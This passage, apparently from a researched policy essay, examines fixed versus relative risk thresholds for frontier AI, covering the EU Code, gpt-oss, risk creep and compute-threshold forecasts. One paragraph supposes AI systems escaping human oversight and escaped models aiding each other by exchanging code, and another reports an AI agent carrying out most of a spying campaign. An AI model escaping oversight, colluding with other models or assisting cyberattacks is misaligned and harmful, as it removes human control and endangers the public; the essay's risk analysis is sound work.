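The Code restricts which models can serve as the reference. A reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out, or its provider must have put it through the Code's full risk assessment and found the risk acceptable. The new model's provider must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards, which is easiest when it made both models, and must have no good reason to think the reference model's risk is unacceptable. Meta's and Microsoft's clauses don't set these conditions, so a dangerous model that is already available makes the next one look less dangerous. Under the Code, such a model shouldn't qualify as a reference. The Code's weak point is that models on the market before it came out can qualify without having gone through its risk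 assessment.

For security, the Code does compare a model with those already available. It exempts a model from the commitment to protect its weights if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. In the earlier example, where novices score 55 with the best open-weight model, a closed model that brought them to 52 might be exempt, although the Code compares the models' general capabilities rather than this score alone. The exemption is stricter than Google DeepMind's clause in one respect, because the closed model must be less capable than the open one, not just similar. As open-weight models improve, the exemption covers more closed models.

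Williams and colleagues conclude that the Code appears to permit comparisons with open models for security. They find it less clear whether a company may also relax its safety measures, such as misuse filters, because of a competitor.

OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document from its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, it announced a Frontier Governance Framework for the EU's Code and California's law on frontier AI, and described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Only the *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on the compute thresholds in those laws, so a model can fall under one framework and not the other.

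### The release of gpt-oss

OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, with both a fixed threshold and current models when it released the model in August 2025. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after release, and users can retrain it to remove its refusals. OpenAI therefore also tested a version that it had trained to be as dangerous as possible.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that this version did not reach the fixed threshold, the High level, in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. The version also generally scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High.

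OpenAI then asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models, including Chinese models such as DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. In the model card published with the release, OpenAI concluded that it would not, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close to the specially trained gpt-oss. According to the accompanying research paper, though, the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology.

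OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to do harm but mostly tested the other models as their developers had released them. The same training might have raised the other models' scores too, so the real gap was probably smaller than the measured one. This strengthens the conclusion that the release of gpt-oss added little.

Both standards favoured release, so OpenAI didn't have to choose between them. They would have conflicted if gpt-oss had reached High but been no better than existing open models. The marginal-risk clause would then have required OpenAI to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and it is hard to see how it could have done that for a model whose safeguards any user can remove.

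## Arguments for and against judging a model against other models

Had gpt-oss reached OpenAI's High level without being any better than existing open-weight models, OpenAI would have had to decide whether holding it back would protect anyone. Supporters of relative thresholds think it would protect very few people. Their case rests on three claims:

1. A safeguard on one model prevents little harm if an equally capable model is available without it.
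2. Developers can measure the risk a model adds more easily than the total risk.
3. A developer that slows down alone may leave the lead to less careful competitors.

Unlike the other two claims, the claim about competitors is a reason to release a model even if the release adds some risk.

### When an equally capable model is already available

In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted the warning to mean that nobody can now restrict such capabilities to well-meaning users, and agreed with that view.

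Tests of open-weight models support this view. The research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, could attack the Firefox browser by using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI gave it. Someone who can run such a model has little need to get past the filters on a closed one.

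Williams and colleagues find this reasoning intuitive but hard to apply. Before a company lowers its safeguards because of a competitor, it has to establish three things:

- The other model has crossed the capability threshold. The company may have only the competitor's publicity and test results that it can't compare with its own. Even judging one's own model is difficult. When Anthropic strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it still didn't know whether the model had definitely passed the threshold that required them.
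- The other model's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some safeguards secret, outsiders can't detect all of them by using the model, and different techniques may work equally well.
- Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. The company has to decide what "meaningfully" means, and which safeguards it can relax and by how much.

A company that is 90% sure of each point, independently of the others, is only 73% sure of all three. Competitive pressure is also likely to bias it towards concluding that it can relax. But if the other model is open-weight, the company can download it and test its abilities and refusals. The lack of information is therefore mainly an objection to comparisons with competitors' closed models.

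Even with perfect information, the total risk of misuse stays the same only if people who want to cause harm know about the unsafe model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together. Williams and colleagues list these three conditions and doubt that they hold.

Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model. Sixty of them know that an unsafe open-weight model exists, and 45 manage to get it running. Ninety-five of the 100 already use another developer's equally capable chatbot. If that developer lowers its safeguards to match the open-weight model, the number of people who can get dangerous help rises from 45 to at least 95.

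How hard it is to switch from a closed model to an open one depends on what others have done with the open model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the AI developer Z.AI, that the largest open-weight models take considerable computing power and expertise to run and retrain. But a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The longer an open model has been available, the more likely it is that somebody has done this, and the less a closed model's safeguards achieve.

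Using two models together can help an attacker even if neither is better overall. Suppose an attack has two steps. One model succeeds at the first step 90% of the time and at the second 20% of the time, and for the other model the rates are reversed. Either model alone completes the attack 18% of the time, but an attacker who uses the better model for each step succeeds 81% of the time. A test that gave each model a single overall score would rate them equal and would not show the added risk of combining them.

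So an available unsafe model makes other developers' safeguards less useful, but it makes them useless only if all three conditions hold.

### Accidents and loss of control

The argument about available models works best for misuse, where an attacker chooses the easiest tool. It fails for accidents, because people harmed by accident aren't looking for a dangerous model. Suppose a chatbot without proper safeguards gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in a million each month. One developer with 100 million users then harms 100 people a month. If a second developer with 200 million users drops the same safeguards, it harms another 200, even though the first unsafe model was already available.

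Williams and colleagues think the total risk is even less likely to stay level for loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight. In their example, one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, and a second could double that. If the two chances are independent, the exact total is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. If both models share the same flaw, the total is lower, because they would tend to fail in the same circumstances. But escaped models could raise the total by helping each other, for example by exchanging code.

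For n independent models that each have a probability p of causing a catastrophe, the total is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This formula exposes a problem with judging each developer by the risk it adds:

| Risk from each model | Total with one model | Total with five models | Added by the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 0.96 points |
| 50% | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1 points |
| 90% | 90% | 99.999% | 0.009 points |

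The fifth model adds the least risk in the last row, where catastrophe is almost certain. Each of the five developers could truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would barely reduce the risk, although withdrawing all five would remove it.

Courts have dealt with a similar defence. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable for failing to protect its workers. A developer that recognises a risk and later weakens its safeguards would also find it hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

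### Measuring the risk a model adds

Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for calculating their absolute probability. A comparison avoids part of this problem. If 10% of novices can complete a dangerous procedure with existing tools and 12% can with a new model, the model raises their success rate by a fifth. A developer can measure this increase without knowing how many people would attempt the procedure.

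*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for comparing an AI system with the process it is meant to replace. An organisation often can't tell how many of either system's decisions are correct, because the outcomes emerge late or never, but it may still be able to find out whether the new system is riskier than the old one. That is also the comparison it needs when deciding whether to switch, because one system will replace the other. But a new AI model usually joins its competitors on the market instead of replacing them, so it can add to the total risk even if it is no riskier than they are.

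A developer also needs more than the proportional increase in risk to judge whether that increase is acceptable. A model that raises the success rate of misuse by a fifth adds 2 expected deaths a year if misuse of existing tools causes 10, and 2,000 if it causes 10,000. The developer still has to estimate the total, or decide that a fifth is acceptable whatever the total.

The choice of baseline also affects how large a trial must be. Suppose 4% of novices succeed with the tools of 2021, 10% with today's best open-weight model and 12% with the new model. A trial needs about 180 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4% and 12% at the usual significance level, but about 3,800 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 12%. A trial of ordinary size would probably find no significant difference from the open-weight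 model, and a developer could mistake this for evidence that the new model adds nothing.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues advise developers to use suitable comparisons to distinguish minimal from substantial increases in risk, and to set thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty. With a margin of 5 points, for instance, a developer would treat a measured gain of 2 points as if it might be 7.

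### Stopping alone

Anthropic used the claim about competitors to justify the 2026 revision of its safety policy, which turned its most demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry. As Williams and Freund explain the argument, the risk of a catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic slowed down to put safeguards in place and others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the revision, didn't expect there to be enough regulation to solve the problem.

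This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all showed restraint, but nobody gains by showing it alone. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 4% if a careful developer leads and 10% if a careless one does, and each has an even chance of leading. The overall risk is then 7%. If the careful developer drops out, the risk rises to 10%. If both slowed down until they had good safeguards, the risk might fall to 1%.

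The argument depends on an assumption about how competition affects the other developer. If the careful company's presence makes both of them hurry, the risks might be 7% and 13% instead of 4% and 10%. The average is then 10%, and the careful company doesn't reduce it by staying in the race. Nobody knows the real risks, and a company that wants to continue has a motive to believe the lower pair.

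A company also doesn't necessarily lose its position by adopting strict safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, that a company with high standards is better prepared for new laws, and that its record may protect its reputation after an incident.

Williams and Freund reacted negatively to Anthropic's revision at first but came to a more favourable view. They accept that the collective action problem is real, and they see three courses that Anthropic could have taken:

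- keep its promise to pause, and fall behind if it had to carry it out
- keep the promise but use its exception for careless competitors, which would give it a reason to describe its added risk as small even when it wasn't
- drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks and plans

They prefer the last, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep. They also welcome the promise to match competitors' better safeguards, which could start a "race to the top", and the regular risk reports, which also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use.

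Their main remaining worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Because a pause would cost the company money, it would be a credible sign of serious danger and might push governments to act. A report of unacceptable risk would have less effect if the company released the model anyway. But a pause might not persuade governments, because a developer may be unable either to rule out a danger or to demonstrate it, as with Claude Opus 4.

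Williams and Freund add that Anthropic, by its own logic, must push harder for regulation, and that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the added openness. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund think it could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, without waiting for other companies.

Any developer, including a careless one, can use the same argument. Williams and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for the rest. Suppose five companies each promise to keep their safeguards only as long as all the others do. If one lowers its safeguards, the other four may all lower theirs at once.

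Anthropic's argument about competitors is that it may sometimes be right to release a dangerous model with less protection than it ought to have. That is not a reason to classify the model as less dangerous. A developer that accepts the argument therefore does not need a relative capability threshold. It can keep a fixed one, state that its model has crossed it, and defend the release by pointing to its competitors.

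### How small additions accumulate

Another objection is that if developers compare each new model with a baseline that includes the models already available, every new model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. This can happen even if developers measure everything correctly and nobody acts carelessly. Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found that developers' policies do not consistently specify whether they use this post-AI baseline or a pre-AI one.

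Suppose a developer may release a model without extra safeguards if it adds no more than 5% to the existing risk, and each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. After n releases, the risk can be up to 1.05ⁿ times its original level.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 9 | 5% | 55% |
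| 14 | 5% | 98% |
| 28 | 5% | 292% |

The risk has roughly doubled after 14 releases and almost quadrupled after 28, yet no developer has broken the rule. The releases can come from different companies, so if five developers each release three models a year, the risk doubles within a year.

A limit on how much risk each release can add also rewards developers for splitting a large increase into smaller ones. A model that adds 20% to the risk would fail the test, but the same developer could pass with four releases that each add 4.6%, even though they would increase the public's risk by about as much over the same period.

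When a model is judged against other models, the accepted level of risk can rise as those models become riskier. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" in its June 2025 report, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, and adds that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model. A pass mark based on the top students' scores can also rise as those students improve, but this makes the examination stricter. According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the total risk could rise without anyone detecting it, and comparisons with competitors can create a false sense of safety.

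In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) fear that comparing new models with earlier AI gradually makes intolerable risks seem normal. Their account of 2025 shows how quickly the baseline can shift. Early that year, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign by itself. Someone who took November's attacks as the baseline would conclude that a new model capable of the earlier extortion campaign added almost no risk.

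The drift isn't inevitable, because defences can improve too. If better security reduces the risk by 3% between releases, 14 releases that each add 5% raise the total by only about 29%. If it reduces the risk by 5%, the total falls slightly. Tse and colleagues note that open-weight models can strengthen defences, because defenders can adapt them and run them on their own systems. But they also warn that small increases compound across releases, and ask developers to review periodically whether the total has changed what they should release. A test that only compares each model with the last one can't show whether defences are keeping up.

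### What a frozen baseline costs

A frozen baseline stops the drift because new models are never added to it. In the table above, a developer that required stronger safeguards once the risk was 50% above its original level would apply them from the ninth release. Splitting a large increase into small steps wouldn't avoid the safeguards, since the total increase over the baseline would be the same.

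Measuring a model against a fixed baseline can call for safeguards that do little good when other developers have already released similar models. Suppose novices score 35 on a test about making a pathogen with the AI of 2023, 55 with a free open-weight model and 57 with a new closed model. Measured from 2023, the new model adds 22 marks and clearly needs strong safeguards. But even if those safeguards work perfectly, would-be attackers can use the free model and still score 55. The developer has paid for safeguards that lower attackers' scores by only 2 marks, and its filters may have refused legitimate biologists.

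The Frontier Model Forum makes this objection on behalf of its members, arguing that a standard fixed in 2023 could handicap a developer if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to sustain it without common rules. It also notes that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If synthetic DNA companies start checking every order for dangerous sequences, a novice with the tools of 2023 can achieve less than in 2023, and the old baseline no longer matches any real alternative.

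Both measurements in the example are correct. The gain of 22 marks shows how much more dangerous the world has become since 2023, which is a reason for governments to act. The gain of 2 shows how little one developer can now change by itself. If a developer reports only the smaller gain, the public has no reason to notice the larger one. Chen and Alaga therefore ask developers to make clear which baseline they use, to be more open about what contributes to the risk, and to prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

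### "Globally at least as good"

Comparing new systems with existing ones is an established practice in safety regulation. European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If the best existing metro has 2 serious accidents per billion passenger-kilometres, a new one may have no more than 2. Once a metro achieves 1, that becomes the limit for the next.

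GAMAB becomes stricter as technology improves, because it compares new systems with the safest existing ones. Clauses that compare a model with the AI tools already available become looser as AI advances, because those tools include the most dangerous models. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine the equivalent in aviation, with a regulator letting an airline lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

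They do mention one field, biosecurity, where people sometimes reason as AI developers do. If several laboratories already work with a virus, specialists may consider the risk from one more laboratory relatively low. But those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, which AI developers mostly lack.

GAMAB also has a gap, because it limits the danger of each system but not the number of systems. If passengers travel twice as far on equally safe metros, there are twice as many accidents. Ziosi and colleagues cite a fixed limit from American aviation, under which a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. This limit also applies to the rate of failures rather than their total number, so regulators who care about the total have to tighten it as traffic grows.

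The Frontier Model Forum suggests a rule for AI that is close to GAMAB. Developers would promise to keep their safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to do the same. If they defined the baseline as the best current practice, each improvement would raise the standard for everyone, but if they defined it as the weakest, the promise would require almost nothing.

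### How quickly open-weight models catch up

How fast a relative threshold rises depends on its reference group. If the threshold is tied to open-weight models, researchers can estimate how far that group trails the best closed models, though the estimate depends on the test. Epoch AI has measured the gap on its own index of general capability and in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute tested cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and *How far behind are open models?* (2026) compared results on 17 benchmarks.

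| Estimate | What the tests measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | Various abilities | 4 to 6 months |
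| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | Various abilities | 8 to 10 months |

Open models lag further behind the frontier on private tests than on public ones, which may mean that some developers tune their models to questions they can see. A general index could make open models look closer to the frontier than they are, so a threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons should use tests of those skills, preferably private ones.

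In Epoch AI's general comparison from May, a four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If open-weight models kept improving at that rate, roughly 2 points a month, a threshold set at the level of the best open-weight model would rise by about 24 points in a year, three times the 8-point gap.

The threshold rises even faster when open models are catching up. AISI found that open models lagged the frontier in cyber capabilities by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in 2026. If the middle of the range fell from 8 months to 5.5 over a year, open models made 14.5 months' worth of frontier progress in 12 months.

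A steady lag between open and closed models creates another difficulty. Suppose both improve by 2 marks a month on a test of dangerous skills, and a new model needs stronger safeguards if it beats the best open model by at least 10 marks. If open models lag by 3 months, the best closed model is only 6 marks ahead, so no model ever crosses the threshold, however dangerous both kinds become. If they lag by 7 months, the newest closed model is 14 marks ahead and crosses the threshold on release. Two months later its lead has shrunk to 10 marks, and after that it would fall below the threshold if reassessed, although no open model would match it for another five months.

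Safeguards on a closed model can keep a new ability away from most attackers only until an open model offers it, which gives defenders those few months to prepare. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI created a similar delay for GLM-5.3 by giving vetted security partners access first and publishing the weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations. A few months may be enough to fix many software flaws before attackers can find them with an open model, but they are much less useful against a biological weapon if developing and distributing a vaccine takes longer.

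## Rules that combine a fixed limit with a relative one for AI

A fixed threshold can require safeguards that achieve little once other developers have caught up, and a relative one can rise until dangerous models fall below it. Regulators could try to limit both errors by combining the two kinds of threshold, as Hofstee's method does for examinations. Training compute is the easiest example to work through, because laws already use it and researchers have forecast how many models will exceed each threshold.

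### How many models a compute threshold catches

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an American export regulation usually called the AI Diffusion rule, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed these and other thresholds by the end of 2028. Their method has four steps:

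1. They project the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.
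4. They draw models at random until they have used up the compute for each size, then count the models above the threshold. They repeat this 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth and concentration.

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The middle columns count every model released by the end of the year, and the last column counts only that year's new models.

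| Year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster each year. In the median forecast, 22 models pass 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. Kumar and Manning warn that this could overstretch regulators and burden many developers unnecessarily. Some of these models would fall outside both European and American law, for example because they will be available only in China. But the forecast probably misses some smaller models because it relies on a database of notable ones.

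Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts more models above 10²⁶ FLOP than Kumar and Manning do. It forecasts about 10 by the start of 2026, 30 a year later and 80 by 2028, compared with their 7, 24 and 47. Its three scenarios for 2030 have 61, 235 and 528 models. The count also depends on what a regulator regards as a separate model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one, because R1 is V3 with further training.

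### Checking the forecasts

Kumar and Manning tested their method on data from 2020 to 2023, and all 24 of the actual counts fell within the 90% intervals. This is weak evidence that the method can predict future counts, because they had fitted it to data that included those years.

A list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 is a better test of the forecasts. It has 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and mentions another 22 that might be, which fits a forecast of 32 to 64 by the end of the year. Only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, compared with a forecast of 3 to 11 by the end of the year. Developers know how much compute they used, but outsiders often have to infer it from a model's test scores. In Epoch AI's checks, such estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

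For 2026, growth in computing power offers only a rough check on Kumar and Manning's forecast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, well below the 4.1-fold growth they assumed. If total AI compute grew 2.6-fold a year from 2024 to 2028, it would reach about a sixth of the level they forecast, and fewer models would pass each threshold. But the leading developers are expanding faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and each dollar buys more computing power than it did a year earlier.

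### A threshold tied to the largest training run

A relative compute threshold could cover every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could fix the threshold for three months at a time, so that developers would know it in advance. Their median forecast is that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year.

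This steadiness comes largely from the assumptions. In a typical run of their simulation, the largest model uses about 16% of the year's training compute, and all models within a factor of ten of it use about 90%, enough for 5.7 models of the largest size. If the models' sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, their average is 39% of the largest, so that compute is enough for about 15 models. These figures change little from year to year, so the count also stays steady, much as Maastricht's rule kept its failure rate near 17%. Epoch AI's scenarios have 3, 11 or 56 models near the largest in 2030.

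A single training run can also move the threshold a long way. Epoch AI's list gives numerical estimates for 25 models. Without Grok-3, the largest is Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 18 models have at least a tenth of that. Grok-3 is about three times as large, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and with it on the list only 6 models qualify, including Grok-3 itself. One company's model would take 13 others out of the rule's scope, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, although their capabilities would be unchanged.

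A fixed compute threshold also doesn't correspond to a fixed level of ability. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute, and Epoch AI cites estimates that efficiency improves between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. After three years at those rates, 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve what once took between 5.8 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Models below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable over time, even as the number of models above it grows. If the threshold instead rises with the largest training run, the models below it can be more capable still.

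### A Hofstee rule for training compute

To illustrate Hofstee's method with invented bounds, suppose regulators would accept a threshold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP and want it to cover between 20 and 150 models.

Models above the threshold correspond to candidates who pass. Hofstee's line joins the lowest acceptable mark to the highest failure rate, which is also the lowest pass rate. The line must therefore run from 20 models at 10²⁵ FLOP to 150 models at 10²⁷. The regulators would lower the threshold to 10²⁵ only if it still covered just 20 models, and would raise it to 10²⁷ only if it still covered 150.

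In Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028, the number of models above the threshold is 165 if the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 if it is 10²⁶. The line rises from 20 to 85 over the same interval. The count starts 145 above the line, and the difference shrinks by 149 over the whole interval, so the two meet 145/149, or 97%, of the way to 10²⁶ on a logarithmic scale. The resulting threshold is 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and about 83 models exceed it.

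The regulators would have to choose between two answers if they paired the lowest threshold with the highest count, though that pairing may seem more natural because a lower threshold catches more models. A line from 150 models at 10²⁵ FLOP to 20 at 10²⁷ would slope the same way as the curve and cross it twice, at 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 99 models and at 2.3 × 10²⁶ with 61.

The next table applies the same bounds to the median forecast for each year. For comparison, it also shows a fixed threshold and a rule that always covers 36 models, both starting from the Hofstee result for 2025.

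| End of | Fixed at 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Hofstee rule | Always 36 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 36 models | 1.7 × 10²⁵ (36 models) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2026 | 64 models | 3.0 × 10²⁵ (51 models) | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 2027 | 100 models | 5.2 × 10²⁵ (67 models) | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2028 | 145 models | 9.4 × 10²⁵ (83 models) | 6.8 × 10²⁶ |

Over three years, the Hofstee threshold rises about fivefold, while the threshold that keeps the count at 36 models rises almost fortyfold. The number of models covered by the Hofstee threshold slightly more than doubles, while the number covered by the fixed threshold quadruples.

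The rule also makes regulators' workload less sensitive to forecast errors. At the two ends of Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals for 2028, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers 45 or 148 models, while the Hofstee rule covers 64 or 111. Developers bear more of the uncertainty, because the threshold could be anywhere from 4.7 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a company planning a training run would not know whether its model would exceed it.

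As in examinations, the line can fail to cross the curve. At the end of 2023, only four known models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, so no acceptable threshold would have covered 20 models. Regulators would also have to decide when to stop counting old models. The forecasts include every model ever released, and if regulators did the same, models that nobody uses any more would keep raising the threshold.

### Ceilings and floors

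A simpler way to combine the two kinds of threshold is to give the relative one a fixed ceiling, a fixed floor or both. A model above the ceiling needs safeguards and a model below the floor does not, whatever other models can do.

The relative rule covers models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model, which was Grok-3 in February 2025. If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's median scenario, the threshold rises from 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 4.5 × 10²⁷ in three years. With a fixed ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, it stops rising in 2027. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2028 would then need safeguards, although it would have less than a tenth of the compute of the largest.

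The ceiling prevents regulators from ignoring a dangerous model just because others are larger. But once the threshold reaches the ceiling, the rule covers more and more models, as any fixed threshold does. Kumar and Manning expect 27 models above 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 9 to 56.

A floor prevents the opposite error of regulating harmless models just because they are the best. In 2020, no model in Kumar and Manning's data had reached even 10²⁴ FLOP, but seven were within a factor of ten of that year's largest. A purely relative rule would have covered all seven, while a floor of 10²⁵ FLOP would have exempted them.

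The EU's AI Act adds a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to a definition based on the most advanced models. The threshold works much like a ceiling, because it keeps covering large models after better ones have overtaken them. Kumar and Manning note, however, that the EU's AI Office can raise or lower it.

A threshold with a floor and a ceiling rises as much as the reference group does between the two limits, and stops rising at the ceiling. Hofstee's threshold rises by only part of the group's improvement throughout its acceptable range. Developers and the public can see when a floor or ceiling applies and why, but Hofstee's threshold is harder to explain because it depends on the whole distribution of models.

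### Exempting models weaker than the best open one

The AI Diffusion rule combined a fixed threshold with a relative exemption. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, with exceptions for certain companies from the United States and 18 allies and partners. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes that these would have been the first export controls on model weights.

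The choice of 10²⁶ already involved a comparison. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that controls on smaller models would not work, since these models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources. It also had an absolute reason, because government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

The rule did not cover open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the most powerful open-weight one, on the grounds that anyone seeking a model for harmful purposes would have "no incentive to divert" the weaker model's weights. In January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that no existing model met the threshold and that the threshold would rise automatically as open-weight models advanced.

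To apply the exemption, officials would have followed three steps:

1. Identify the most capable open-weight model, using an aggregate of common benchmarks.
2. Estimate how much compute it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
3. Exempt every closed model trained with less compute than that.

The effective threshold for closed models is the higher of the fixed limit, 10²⁶ operations, and the answer to the second step. If that answer is 3 × 10²⁶, the threshold rises to 3 × 10²⁶. If the best open-weight model needs only 5 × 10²⁵, the threshold stays at 10²⁶, because closed models below that limit are already free of controls.

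The exemption was meant to avoid guarding a closed model when a better one was free to download. But the rule compared models by training compute, not ability. The Bureau noted that closed-model developers could get more out of the same compute with secret methods. If a developer's methods are three times as efficient as the published ones, a model trained with 2.9 × 10²⁶ operations is as capable as one trained with 8.7 × 10²⁶ using published methods. It would be much more capable than the best open-weight model and still be exempt.

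The exempt level also could not fall. To give exporters certainty, the rule specified that better algorithms should not reduce it. If published methods became three times as efficient, a closed developer could match the best open-weight model with 10²⁶ operations, but models trained with up to 3 × 10²⁶ would remain exempt. So even a developer without secret methods could export a model considerably more capable than anything available for download.

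An aggregate benchmark score can also hide a dangerous skill. A closed model may average 75 against an open model's 80 but score much higher in biology. Someone who wanted to make a pathogen would then have a reason to steal the closed model.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects more broadly that the rule covered only a narrow class of models because it left out those with public weights. It argues that the government can't effectively restrict the spread of advanced capabilities once weights are public. That supports the exemption for weaker closed models, but it also means the rule would protect less and less as open models improved.

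No one knows how the exemption would have worked in practice, because the government announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Bureau has now formally repealed the rule, according to Gayed (2026) in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

An exemption of this kind could also have a ceiling. For example, a regulator could require safeguards for any closed model that scores at least 50 on a test of dangerous skills, but exempt models that score below both the best open-weight model and a ceiling of 70.

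| Best open-weight model | Threshold with the exemption | Threshold with the exemption and a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 75 | 75 | 70 |
| 90 | 90 | 70 |

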